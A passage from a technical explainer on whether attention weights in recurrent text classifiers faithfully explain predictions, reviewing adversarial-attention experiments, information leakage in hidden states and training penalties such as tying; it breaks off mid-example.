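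That last claim seems too strong. If a model gives the same prediction under almost any attention weights, then its particular weights did not determine the prediction, and this is worth knowing even if the model would never produce the other weights by itself. The objection is stronger against using the adversarial heatmaps as rival explanations, since they do not describe anything that a model did.

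Wiegreffe and Pinter's other objection is that attention provides "an explanation; not *the* explanation". A binary classifier reduces a text to a single score, and an average IMDB review has 179 attention weights that contribute to it. Many combinations of weights give the same score, so Wiegreffe and Pinter find it unsurprising that alternatives could be found by Jain and Wallace, who could search separately for each text.

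This explains why alternative attention weights can exist, but not why there are so many. If only one hidden state had a strongly negative value, moving attention away from it would change the score.

Jain and Wallace considered the possibility that a prediction has several good explanations. They would want the model to highlight all of them, but they accept that others may be satisfied with a heatmap that shows only enough evidence for the prediction. If a review contains both "terrible" and "awful", the disagreement is about whether the heatmap should highlight both words. It is harder to defend moving attention from "waste" to "was" in this way, because "was" expresses no opinion.

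Wiegreffe and Pinter also object to the exclusivity requirement less broadly than their slogan suggests. They reject it for explanations that only have to be plausible. For faithful explanations, they call the requirement well-defined and agree that if a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, its attention does not show how its inputs lead to its outputs. They wanted to test this with real trained models. Their conference slides list three conditions for attention to be a faithful explanation: the model should need it for good performance, it should be hard to manipulate, and the weights should still be useful outside the network that produced them.

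### Training with uniform weights and substituting them later

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether attention was necessary by training the same BiLSTM with every attention weight fixed at the same value. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 on Anemia and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB. It fell by only 0.009 on SST, 0.008 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.004 on AG News. They dropped the two news datasets from their later experiments, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and kept SST as a borderline case.

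This is a large concession for AG News and 20 Newsgroups. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that results on these datasets are not evidence about attention in general, but somebody who has trained a news classifier still shouldn't read its attention heatmap as an explanation.

They trained the model with uniform weights, which tests whether the task requires learned attention, since the LSTM can adapt its hidden states to a plain average. This is easy to confuse with making the weights uniform after normal training, which tests whether the finished model depends on the weights it learned. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) did both in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*. The table gives accuracy in percent with learned weights, then the change in percentage points.

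| Task | Learned weights | Uniform in training and testing | Uniform in testing only | Shuffled in testing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| IMDB | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Yelp | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| MNLI | 61.1 | −26.6 | −28.7 | −27.6 |
| CNN questions | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |

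On IMDB, a model trained with uniform attention weights scores only 0.8 points lower than one that learns them, so the task hardly needs learned attention. But a model that did learn attention loses 6.3 points when its weights are made uniform after training, which means that at least 6.3% of the reviews changed class. A model can therefore depend on its attention weights even if another model would have managed without them, and a small loss from training with uniform weights is a weak reason to ignore a dataset. On AG News and SST, neither change made much difference, so both are poor choices for testing whether attention explains anything.

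Accuracy is also a coarser measure than the one Jain and Wallace used. A probability can fall from 0.95 to 0.6 without changing the predicted class, so a small loss of accuracy doesn't show that the predicted probabilities stayed the same.

### Eight random seeds and a trained adversary

A divergence of 0.5 between two heatmaps is hard to interpret unless we know how much attention varies between ordinary models. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained the base model with eight random seeds and compared the attention weights. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST. On Diabetes, they varied a lot for patients without the disease, so Wiegreffe and Pinter consider Jain and Wallace's large divergences for those patients less impressive.

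Variation between seeds can also count against attention. If retraining a model gives a different heatmap for the same patient but nearly the same prediction, the heatmap is a dubious guide to why the patient got that prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter likewise suggest in their slides that attention might be a bad explanation if trained models can vary in their attention and still make similar predictions.

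For the main experiment, they trained a whole new model, M_a, to imitate the base model's predictions with different attention. Its loss for each text is

L = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

where b stands for the base model. The first term punishes the adversary for making different predictions. The second rewards it for different attention, most of all for putting weight where the base model put almost none. Raising λ makes different attention more important relative to accurate imitation. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this produces one set of parameters that has to work for every text, and the model computes its own attention weights.

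In the next table, "matched adversary" is the model with the best F1 among those with an average divergence above 0.4. The λ = 0 model was trained only to imitate the predictions, so its divergence measures how much the attention differs when training does not reward a difference.

| Dataset | Base F1 | JSD at λ = 0 | Matched adversary: F1 / TVD / JSD | λ = 0.001: F1 / TVD / JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
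| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.098 | 0.775 / 0.015 / 0.409 | 0.690 / 0.051 / 0.646 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.056 | 0.942 / 0.017 / 0.481 | 0.938 / 0.030 / 0.576 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.075 | 0.823 / 0.036 / 0.514 | 0.815 / 0.038 / 0.623 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.043 | 0.906 / 0.014 / 0.405 | 0.905 / 0.022 / 0.615 |

On IMDB, the adversary's attention has little in common with the base model's, with an average divergence of 0.615. Yet the adversary's F1 is 0.905, and its predicted probabilities differ from the base model's by only 0.022 on average. This greatly weakens the objection that no real model would produce such weights. On Diabetes, the adversary lost more performance, with F1 falling to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646, and the loss was clearest for patients who had the disease.

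Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted the change in predictions against the change in attention as λ increased. If the predictions change quickly, attention is hard to manipulate, which supports its use as a faithful explanation. On most datasets the predictions changed slowly at first, which Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge supports the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. On SST, the attention could change almost without limit while the predictions stayed the same. But they maintain that Jain and Wallace considerably exaggerated the problem, because Jain and Wallace's method, which searches one text at a time, changed the attention more and the predictions less than any trained adversary did. For one review, which praised "brilliant and moving performances", Jain and Wallace's method put all the attention on a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still gave several words more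 than 10% each.

A trained adversary with its own LSTM may reach the same predictions in another way, so the base model's heatmap could still be faithful to the base model. The worry is more practical when the person training a model wants its heatmap to mislead. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi et al., 2019) showed that people can train models to display misleading attention.

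### Attention weights as a guide for a simpler network

Wiegreffe and Pinter's remaining test asks whether the learned weights are any use to a model that cannot mix words. They replaced the LSTM with a small network that transforms each embedding separately, and combined its outputs using weights fixed in advance for each text. They compared uniform weights, weights that this simple network learned for itself, weights from the base LSTM, and weights from the adversary trained with λ = 0.001. The figures are F1 scores:

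| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Base LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple network did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. On IMDB, the guided network also beat the BiLSTM trained with uniform attention (0.905 compared with 0.879). Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the weights aren't arbitrary and contain information about which words are important that doesn't depend on the model.

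Adversarial weights did much worse on IMDB and SST, where they were less useful than uniform weights. The exception was Anemia, where the adversary scored 0.932 and the base LSTM 0.931. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that the adversary couldn't move as far from the base model's attention on this dataset because a few words identify many of the positive cases. The adversary's average divergence was lower on Anemia, but only slightly (about 0.58, compared with more than 0.61 on the other datasets), so this probably doesn't fully explain the result.

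The test shows that the base LSTM tends to put its attention on words that help with the task, but not that the weights faithfully reflect how the LSTM itself used those words. The weights can also bring context into the simple network, which processes each word in isolation, because they come from an LSTM that processes the whole text. For example, that LSTM might give "good" less weight after "not".

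Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that the adversary's heatmap is a worse explanation of the reviews, but this is also a problem for defenders of attention, because it means that an accurate LSTM classifier can have a heatmap that points to the wrong words. On IMDB, the adversary has an F1 of 0.905, but the word-by-word network scores only 0.700 with the adversary's weights. So the adversary puts much of its attention at positions where the words themselves carry little information about sentiment, and it still classifies the reviews accurately. Presumably its LSTM has carried information from other words into the hidden states at those positions.

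### Why tasks with two inputs behave differently

In the table of accuracies from Vashishth and colleagues, changing the weights costs at most 8 points on tasks with a single text and at least 26 on tasks with two. Vashishth and colleagues argue that attention in a single-text classifier is really a gating unit, meaning a component that scales each hidden state up or down. A standard gate has the form

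f(X) ⊙ σ(g(X))

where X is the input. If f leaves the hidden states unchanged, g is the additive scoring formula and a softmax replaces σ, the result is ordinary attention. The score at each position depends only on the hidden state there and on fixed parameters. With two texts, the scores for one text depend on the other as well, and the two forms no longer match. They conclude that the weights in single-text tasks do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction, while those in two-text tasks do.

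The algebra is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A gate that lets one hidden state through and blocks the others has a large effect on the prediction, and a reader could learn something from its settings. The evidence for the conclusion has to come from the experiments.

Those experiments are less clear than the size of the losses suggests. Training with uniform weights left accuracy at 33.9% on SNLI and 34.5% on MNLI, close to the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three possible answers. This is to be expected, because the classifier receives only a weighted sum of the first sentence's hidden states, and the second sentence can affect the answer only through the attention weights. Making the weights uniform therefore removes the second sentence's influence, and judging whether one sentence follows from another requires both. The result shows that attention is essential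 to this model, but not that its largest weights identify the decisive words.

Translation is a better comparison, because the model still receives information from the whole source sentence when the weights are uniform. On a small English-German dataset, the translation score fell from 31.3 to 20.9 when Vashishth and colleagues trained with uniform weights, and to 1.9 when they substituted uniform weights after training. A translation model needs different source words for each word it writes, so giving it the same average every time makes its translations worse.

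They also asked people to judge heatmaps from IMDB and from bAbI, a set of short artificial stories with questions. For each task, the judges saw 100 heatmaps with learned weights and 100 with shuffled weights, and said whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the prediction. After shuffling, the IMDB model predicted correctly with irrelevant top words in 74.5% of cases. The bAbI model did so in 14.5% of cases, mostly because it now got the answer wrong.

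In two-text tasks, however, a deliberate search can still find different weights that give almost the same prediction. Jain and Wallace found adversarial weights for individual SNLI and question-answering examples that changed the output by 0.005 or less. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that in the question-answering examples, the adversarial weights had moved to another occurrence of the right kind of word, which could be a reasonable alternative explanation. In one bAbI story, both John and Sandra travel to the garden, and the question is where Sandra is. A search can find the other "garden", which a random shuffle is unlikely to do.

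### Information in the hidden states

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, used mutual information to test whether the hidden states with the most attention also had the most information about the model's output. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and using it doesn't involve changing a trained model's weights.

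They ranked the positions in each test text by attention weight, then collected the top-ranked hidden state from every text into one group, the second-ranked into another, and so on. Mutual information is hard to estimate for long vectors, so they sorted the hidden states into 50 to 200 clusters and used the cluster labels instead. They compared the groups' ranking by attention with their ranking by mutual information, using a version of Kendall's τ that gives more importance to heavily weighted positions. For a BiLSTM with additive attention, the average τ was 0.92. Across all the encoders they tried, it was 0.80 for additive attention and 0.45 for dot-product attention.

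They then repeated the measurement on adversaries trained as in Wiegreffe and Pinter. On the classification tasks, τ fell by between 0.02 and 0.09. On AG News, τ fell by only 0.05, even though the adversary's attention had a divergence of 0.664 from the base model's, close to the maximum. The attention had moved to almost entirely different positions but still fell on the most informative hidden states. This fits the explanation that the adversary's LSTM had moved the information as well. Wen and colleagues also tried to build adversaries for SNLI and bAbI, but the method did not produce different attention there, which agrees with Vashishth and colleagues' view that these tasks are different.

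Much of τ seems to come from the attention component. When Wen and colleagues froze the hidden states and trained a new attention component, τ stayed the same or rose slightly. When they fixed the attention scores and trained the rest of the model, τ fell on every dataset, by 0.07 on SNLI and by more than 1 on several others. The LSTM did not reliably move information to the positions with high attention scores.

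A high τ is limited evidence that attention is faithful. The model computes its output from the weighted sum of the hidden states, so the states with the largest weights should have the most in common with the output almost by construction. The measure also pools hidden states across a whole test set, so it cannot show whether any single heatmap is faithful. The most important limitation, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge, is that they connect the output to the hidden states and not to the words. Their results support inferring from a large weight that a hidden state is important, but don't address whether the corresponding word is important too.

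### What the exchange settled

By the end of 2019, the two sides disagreed about fewer facts than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that alternative attention distributions exist for LSTMs on some classification tasks, and wrote that this should make people cautious about treating attention as the one true, faithful account of a prediction. Jain and Wallace had also found cases where the weights clearly mattered.

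The exchange also made it hard to defend one answer for every case. Changing the weights affects the prediction for a patient with diabetes but hardly affects it for a business story, though both classifiers have the same design. In AIhub's *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), Wiegreffe and Pinter caution against a single general conclusion and encourage researchers to test each task and model separately.

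Researchers disagreed about what a test should hold fixed. Replacing the attention weights in a trained model isolates their effect but creates a combination of weights and hidden states that training never produced. Retraining the model avoids that problem but also changes the hidden states, so the result applies to a different model. Bibal and colleagues describe an argument by Grimsley and colleagues (2020) that no experiment can avoid this difficulty, because the effect of attention on the output can't be separated from the rest of the network. Grimsley and colleagues conclude that attention weights alone can't be a causal explanation.

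Neither side measured how much information the hidden state at "was" contained about the word "was" itself. If it mostly contained information about "waste", the two heatmaps of the film review would highlight the same evidence at different positions, and the word labels under them would be misleading.

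## Whether a hidden state still represents its word

In Jain and Wallace's example film review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" left the probability of "positive" at 0.01. This is hard to explain unless the hidden state at "was" pushes the classifier strongly towards "negative", even though the word itself expresses no sentiment. Tutek and Šnajder found a simple way to calculate what each hidden state would predict by itself, and their method explains why replacing the attention weights so often leaves the prediction unchanged.

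### The prediction as a weighted average

The classifier's logit is its final score before σ turns it into a probability. Writing out the summary vector gives

w · s + b = w · (Σ_t α_t h_t) + b = Σ_t α_t (w · h_t) + b

The attention weights sum to 1, so b equals Σ_t α_t b and can move inside the sum:

w · s + b = Σ_t α_t (w · h_t + b) = Σ_t α_t ℓ_t

Here ℓ_t = w · h_t + b is the token-level logit, which the classifier would output if h_t received all the attention. Applying σ to it gives the token-level prediction. The final logit is exactly the attention-weighted average of the token-level logits for any weights that sum to 1, including shuffled and adversarial ones, as long as the hidden states stay fixed and a linear classifier comes directly after the attention.

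The final logit is an attention-weighted average of the token-level logits, so it always lies between the smallest and largest of them. If the token-level logits are nearly equal, changing the attention weights cannot move the prediction far. The final logit can change by at most the gap between the largest and smallest token-level logits, multiplied by the share of attention that moves.

Suppose a model gives three words the attention weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The table shows the probability of "positive" for two sets of token-level logits, first with these weights and then with two replacement weightings.

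| Token-level logits | Learned weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | Uniform weights | Weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 2.2, 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 0, 2.7, 0 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

In the first row, the learned weights give a logit of 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 2.1 = 2.17, and σ(2.17) is 0.90. The two rows have the same heatmap and original prediction, but the prediction depends on the word with 80% of the attention only in the second row. In the first row, the token-level predictions are 0.88, 0.90 and 0.89, so any of the three hidden states alone would have given nearly the same prediction.

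Tutek's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Extending the recurrent neural network model for improved compositional modelling*, presents token-level predictions as a thought experiment in which one word receives all the attention. If hidden states represented their words, a positive word should give a positive prediction and a neutral word one near 0.5. In the SST sentence he plots, the base model predicts confidently whichever word gets the attention.

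Tutek and Šnajder also averaged the token-level probabilities over correctly classified texts. On AG News, the average was 0.887 with additive attention. Most words in a news story give little indication of whether it is world or business news, so their hidden states must contain a lot of information from elsewhere in the story. But an average doesn't show how much the token-level predictions vary, and that variation determines whether the weights matter. Ten words at 0.7 give the same average as five at 0.95 and five at 0.45.

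Tutek and Šnajder noticed that when the base model was unsure about a sentence, its token-level predictions looked much like those of models trained with their penalties. They suspect that information from other words dominates a hidden state only when the model is confident. The evidence is weak because it comes from inspecting a few plots. Also, if the whole sentence gives the model no clear answer, the token-level predictions will be near 0.5 whether the hidden states summarise the sentence or represent neutral words.

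### Lateral leakage and vertical blockage

Tutek attributes the problem to two faults in how recurrent networks pass information. Lateral information leakage occurs when information from neighbouring words outweighs a word's own information in its hidden state. Vertical information blockage occurs when a word's information is lost between its embedding and its hidden state.

Recurrence makes leakage possible. The memory at word t includes f_t ⊙ c_{t−1}, so a forget gate near 1 carries everything the network has accumulated into the current state. In a bidirectional LSTM, this happens from both sides. Blockage can occur at the input gate, which keeps the current word's content out of the memory when it is near 0, or at the output gate, which keeps the memory out of the hidden state when it is near 0. A word's identity can also be lost before it reaches the gates, if the network computes nearly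 the same candidate content for "puck" as for "goalie".

In the earlier example, the forget gate was 0.95 and the input gate 0.05, so the old memory survived and "waste" barely entered it. These two faults can also occur separately.

Blockage can occur without leakage, meaning that a hidden state loses information about its own word but takes in none from other words. Suppose the input and forget gates are both near 0 at the word "the". The memory empties, and the hidden state contains almost nothing about "the" or its neighbours. In a milder case, each hidden state encodes only whether its own word is positive, negative or neutral. "Terrible" and "awful" then have the same hidden state, so the word can't be identified from it. Attention could still be a perfectly faithful explanation in this milder case, because the evidence in each hidden state comes from the word at that position.

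*Leakage without blockage.* The gates act on each entry of the memory separately. Suppose 100 of the 150 entries in a hidden state record the current word in full, while the other 50 accumulate the sentiment of the whole text. The word is easy to recover from its hidden state. But if the classifier's weight vector w is close to zero on the first 100 entries, those entries have almost no influence on the prediction, and every token-level logit reflects the sentiment of the whole text.

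Of the two, leakage damages a heatmap more directly, because it gives neutral words the token-level logits of the decisive ones. Tutek measures leakage by replacing the trained model's attention weights and seeing how much its performance falls. However, a small fall doesn't necessarily indicate leakage. In a review that consists of "brilliant, moving, superb", each word supports the same prediction, so the weights could matter very little even without leakage.

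Tutek also found less leakage in plain recurrent networks, which have no gates, than in LSTMs and GRUs (gated recurrent units, a simpler gated design). He attributes the difference to training rather than to the gates, because plain networks converge less well and overfit more slowly. If he is right, leakage results partly from how thoroughly a network has fitted its training labels.

### Why a classification loss does not preserve the word

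Tutek and Šnajder argue that training on sequence classification does not reward a model for retaining its input. The loss compares the predicted probability with the correct label, so hidden states that lead to the same probability have the same loss, whether or not they preserve the words.

The gradient makes this clearer. Let y be 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to h_t, through the summary vector and with the attention weights held fixed, is

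(ŷ − y) α_t w

Because training moves against the gradient, it pushes every hidden state in the direction of w in a positive text and in the opposite direction in a negative one, by an amount proportional to the state's attention weight. The gradient has other terms, because h_t also affects the attention scores and the hidden states at other positions, but none of them measures how similar h_t is to the embedding e_t.

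This suggests how leakage arises. In an encoder that processes each word separately, "the" has the same hidden state in every text, so the training updates from positive and negative texts largely cancel. An LSTM also processes the surrounding words, so it can give "the" different hidden states in the two kinds of text. The updates then no longer cancel, and the network can reduce its loss by making the hidden state of "the" indicate positive sentiment in positive reviews and negative sentiment in negative ones.

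Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, describe a more general version of this argument, the information bottleneck. On this view, training compresses the input by keeping what helps predict the output and discarding the rest. They add that a single word's representation can serve both to predict an output from that position and to supply information to other positions. In a sentiment classifier, neither function requires the hidden state at "Paris" to distinguish Paris from Rome.

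Voita and colleagues also cite Zhang and Bowman (2018), who found that they could predict a word's identity better from an untrained LSTM's representations than from a trained one's. An LSTM with random parameters still passes on a scrambled version of each word, so training seems to remove some of what the architecture would otherwise preserve.

Tutek and Šnajder note that the LSTM architecture itself has a bias towards forgetting, since its gates will not always be fully open. This bias affects neighbouring words as well as the current one. With a forget gate of 0.95, about 36% of a memory entry survives 20 steps, and only 0.6% survives 100. Forgetting can therefore explain blockage, but it reduces leakage over long distances unless training has pushed the forget gates very close to 1.

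A classification loss doesn't penalise a network for keeping a word's identity in its hidden state, so a network with spare capacity could keep it and still predict the label. How much the network keeps has to be measured.

### A word in context and a summary of the sentence

The task requires hidden states to mix in some information from neighbouring words, so they should not simply copy their words' embeddings. Suppose each word had the same token-level logit in every text, positive for "good" and negative for "bad". The final logit lies between the token-level logits, so "not good" can be negative only if the logit of "not" is negative, while "not bad" can be positive only if that logit is positive. No attention weights can get both phrases right, so at least one word's hidden state must depend on the words around it.

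When "good" follows "not", its hidden state can legitimately have a negative logit, because it represents the word as the sentence uses it. Tutek and Šnajder accordingly attribute an attention weight in a BiLSTM to the word in context. A heatmap that shades "good" to explain a negative prediction can be faithful even if it looks strange.

A strongly negative logit at "Paris" in "The film, which opens in Paris, is not good" is different, because the sentence does not use "Paris" as a criticism. The hidden state there must encode the sentiment of the whole sentence. Jukić and colleagues think this is usual in recurrent models. They argue that the hidden states are often so similar that each represents the sequence more than its own word in context.

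There is no sharp boundary between a hidden state that represents its word in context and one that summarises the sentence. A bidirectional LSTM might store the meaning of "not good" at "not", at "good" or at both, and each choice seems reasonable. If the entire review is "Not good", the word in context and the sentence summary are practically the same.

In longer texts, swapping words would help to tell whether a hidden state represents its own word in context or summarises the sentence. If the hidden state at "Paris" represents Paris in context, replacing "Paris" with "Rome" should change it a lot, and replacing "good" with "bad" at the end of the sentence should change it only a little. If it summarises the sentence, the second swap should change it more than the first.

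### Conicity

A cruder check is whether the hidden states in a text point in similar directions. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured this with conicity. For a text with n hidden states H = {h_1, …, h_n} and mean h̄ = (1/n) Σ_t h_t,

conicity(H) = (1/n) Σ_t cos(h_t, h̄)

where cos(h_t, h̄) is the cosine of the angle between the hidden state and the mean. Conicity is 1 when all the hidden states point the same way. They then lie in a narrow cone, and so does every weighted average of them. Mohankumar and colleagues argue that very different attention weights will therefore produce similar summary vectors and similar predictions.

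The hidden states (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a mean of (3, 0). Each has a cosine of 3/√10 with that mean, so the conicity is 0.95. Attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the summary vector (3, 0.8), and swapping the weights turns it by about 30°, to (3, −0.8). For the states (1, 3) and (1, −3), the conicity is 0.32, and the same swap turns the summary vector by about 135°.

But the prediction also depends on the direction of w. If w is (0, 1) and b is zero, swapping the weights in the first pair moves the probability from 0.69 to 0.31, despite the high conicity. If w is (1, 0), swapping the weights in the second pair doesn't change the probability, because both token-level logits are 1. High conicity makes it more likely that the weights don't matter, but whether they do depends on the token-level logits.

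Mohankumar and colleagues measured the conicity of hidden states in ordinary LSTMs on classification, sentence-pair and question-answering tasks. The average ranged from 0.43 on one of the bAbI question-answering tasks to 0.77 on 20 Newsgroups and the drug reaction tweets. For comparison, vectors with random directions had a conicity of 0.25 on SST, 0.08 on IMDB and 0.02 on Anemia and Diabetes.

The random values differ mainly because the texts differ in length. If n vectors have equal length and are all at right angles, their conicity is 1/√n, which is 0.23 for 19 words and 0.02 for 2,188 words. Raw conicity values therefore cannot be compared between datasets. The conicity of 0.46 on Anemia is 23 times the random value, while the 0.68 on SST is less than three times the random value.

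"Narrow cone" also seems too strong. A cosine of 0.77 is an angle of about 40°, and a cosine of 0.43 is about 65°, so the hidden states have a lot in common but are not close to identical. Conicity is also a poor guide to which datasets have robust predictions. It was 0.61 on Diabetes, yet shuffling the weights in Jain and Wallace's model had a large effect on predictions for patients with the disease. This may be because a few of the nearly two thousand hidden states can determine a prediction without much effect on the average.

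Mohankumar and colleagues found another sign of leakage in how much attention punctuation received. On Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11.0% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the attention. On Amazon reviews, it made up 10.5% of the tokens and received 34.0% of the attention. They suggest this may be because hidden states summarise the entire context. That would make sense for a full stop at the end of a review, because a left-to-right LSTM has processed all the words by then. A full stop expresses no opinion, so any evidence of the reviewer's opinion in its hidden state must have come from other words.

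### Estimating how much of the word is left

Neither conicity nor the token-level logits measure blockage, since a hidden state can resemble its neighbours and still identify its word. Tutek and Šnajder therefore estimated the mutual information between embeddings and hidden states. For two quantities with a limited number of values, it is

I(X; Y) = Σ_x Σ_y P(x, y) log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

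Like Wen and colleagues, Tutek and Šnajder replaced the vectors with cluster labels. They adapted their procedure from Voita and colleagues:

1. Choose 1,000 words from the vocabulary.
2. Collect up to a million occurrences of those words, with the embedding and hidden state for each.
3. Sort the embeddings into 1,000 clusters of similar vectors, and separately sort the hidden states into 1,000 clusters.
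4. Count how often each embedding cluster occurs with each hidden-state cluster, and put these frequencies into the formula.

They did this for the 1,000 most frequent words. The words that decide a prediction are often not among the most frequent, so they also did it for a random sample that still favoured common words.

For example, with two equally common words and two clusters of hidden states, the mutual information between word and cluster is ln 2, or 0.69, if "waste" always falls in the first cluster and "great" in the second. If each word falls in its own cluster only 80% of the time, the mutual information is 0.19. If the clusters separate positive from negative reviews, and "film" and "actor" each occur equally often in both, the mutual information between those two words and the clusters is 0.

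Tutek clusters word embeddings and hidden states separately, then tests whether one cluster label helps to predict the other. If embedding cluster 12 always goes with hidden-state cluster 840, the link is perfect. His thesis illustrates the method by asking whether a word's embedding and hidden state have the same label, which is a little misleading because the numbering is arbitrary.

For the most frequent words, the base model's values ranged from 1.57 on 20 Newsgroups to 3.71 on Anemia. Tutek and Šnajder don't state a unit, but if they used natural logarithms, the maximum for 1,000 equally common words would be 6.9. The maximum is lower for real text, where some words are much more common. A model that adds each embedding directly to its hidden state is a more useful reference, and it scored between 4.3 and 5.5. Compared with that model, the base model had lost a lot of information about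 its words.

The estimate can be too low because clustering discards detail. If hidden states differ mainly in the sentiment of the text, the clusters will mostly follow sentiment and may miss a smaller part of the state that identifies the word. The estimate can also be too high because the sample is limited. A table of 1,000 by 1,000 clusters has a million cells, so even a million occurrences average only one per cell, and chance pairings look like real information. This bias is probably worse on SST, whose training sentences total only about 110,000 words.

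Voita and colleagues estimated mutual information using five million occurrences and 10,000 clusters. They warned that it is difficult to estimate from finite samples and checked their findings with other methods. *How does Architecture Influence the Base Capabilities of Pre-trained Language Models?* (2024) applied the approach to transformers, using 6.94 million tokens and 2,000 clusters. Comparing two models on the same texts is safer than comparing datasets, because the estimation errors are more likely to be similar.

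With that caution, the three measures can be put side by side for ordinary models. The conicity values are from Mohankumar and colleagues, who did not test AG News, and the rest are from Tutek and Šnajder's base model with additive attention.

| Dataset | Conicity (random vectors) | Average token-level probability | Mutual information, frequent words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.77 (0.13) | 0.811 | 1.57 |
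| AG News | – | 0.887 | 1.94 |
| SST | 0.68 (0.25) | 0.712 | 2.32 |
| IMDB | 0.69 (0.08) | 0.625 | 2.46 |
| Anemia | 0.46 (0.02) | 0.568 | 3.71 |

Of the four datasets with all three measures, 20 Newsgroups has the most similar hidden states, the highest token-level probabilities and the least information about individual words, while Anemia is the opposite on all three. Text length may be part of the reason, since an LSTM gradually loses earlier information and cannot easily keep the same prediction in its hidden states across 2,000 words. Length can't explain everything, though, because 20 Newsgroups posts are much longer than SST sentences, yet their hidden states contain less information about individual words.

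## Training methods that bind hidden states to input words

Tutek and Šnajder tried four ways of making a network keep each word's identity in its hidden state, which a classification loss does not reward. Concatenation and a residual connection build the word's embedding into the hidden state, while tying and masked language modelling add a second loss during training. Tutek and Šnajder later tested these methods on a wider range of recurrent networks in *Toward Practical Usage of the Attention Mechanism as a Tool for Interpretability* (2022).

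### Adding the embedding to the hidden state

Let r_t be the LSTM's output at position t, which has been the hidden state until now. Concatenation places the embedding next to it, giving a longer vector:

h_t = [r_t ; e_t]

A residual connection adds the two vectors together:

h_t = r_t + e_t

The attention component and the classifier then use the new h_t. Residual connections usually serve another purpose, letting gradients bypass nonlinear functions, where they can vanish or explode. Tutek uses both methods as baselines and regards them as realistic upper bounds on how much of the input a hidden state can retain.

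The classifier can still ignore a word that is kept in the hidden state. With concatenation, training can leave the classifier's weights for the embedding close to zero. A residual connection forces the classifier to apply the same weights w to the embedding e_t and the LSTM output r_t, but the LSTM output can still outweigh the embedding. If w · e_t is 0.1 at "the" and w · r_t is 2.5, the token-level logit is 2.6 (taking b as zero), and nearly all of it could come from other words. Both baselines therefore address vertical information blockage but still allow lateral information leakage.

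### The tying penalty

Tying keeps the base model's architecture and adds a penalty to its training loss:

L = L_task + (δ/T) Σ_t ‖h_t − e_t‖²

Here T is the number of words, ‖h_t − e_t‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two vectors, and δ sets the strength of the penalty. (Tutek's thesis includes δ in the penalty and again when adding the penalty to the task loss, which would square it. The 2020 paper includes it only once.) The penalty applies only during training, so a tied model makes predictions in the same way as the base model and with the same amount of computation.

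Jukić and colleagues give two reasons why the penalty should help. It aligns the space of hidden states with the space of embeddings, and it pulls each state towards its own word's embedding. Different words have different embeddings, so their hidden states should also move apart.

The tying penalty is easily confused with weight tying, an older technique for language models. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016) recommends making the table of vectors that scores the output words identical to the table of input embeddings. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) notes that this greatly reduces the number of parameters. The tying penalty applies to hidden states instead, and only discourages them from moving away from the embeddings. Tutek and Šnajder sometimes call their penalty "weight tying" too, and they use the older technique in their masked-word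 method.

The derivative of the penalty with respect to one hidden state is

(2δ/T)(h_t − e_t)

so the pull towards the embedding grows in proportion to the distance. The task loss contributes the gradient from the previous section, (ŷ − y) α_t w. If we ignore the other routes by which h_t affects the loss, the two balance when

h_t − e_t = (T α_t / 2δ)(y − ŷ) w

The right-hand side shows that the state moves only along w, the one direction that affects the prediction. It moves further when the prediction is still wrong and when the word has a large share of the attention. The factor T α_t is 1 for a word with an average share and close to 0 for a word that gets almost no attention, so the state of such a word stays close to its embedding. In this simplified picture, a hidden state leaves its embedding only where this helps classification.

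A real LSTM cannot set each hidden state independently, because one set of parameters produces all of them. Its outputs also lie between −1 and 1, so it cannot match an embedding entry such as 1.4. Some of the remaining distance between hidden states and embeddings is therefore just copying error.

### One step on a two-dimensional state

Take the neutral word "film" in a positive review of ten words, with these invented values:

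- embedding e_t = (0.1, 0.9)
- hidden state h_t = (0.8, 0.3)
- classifier weights w = (2, 0) and b = 0
- attention weight α_t = 0.1
- current prediction ŷ = 0.8, with the correct label y = 1
- penalty strength δ = 1

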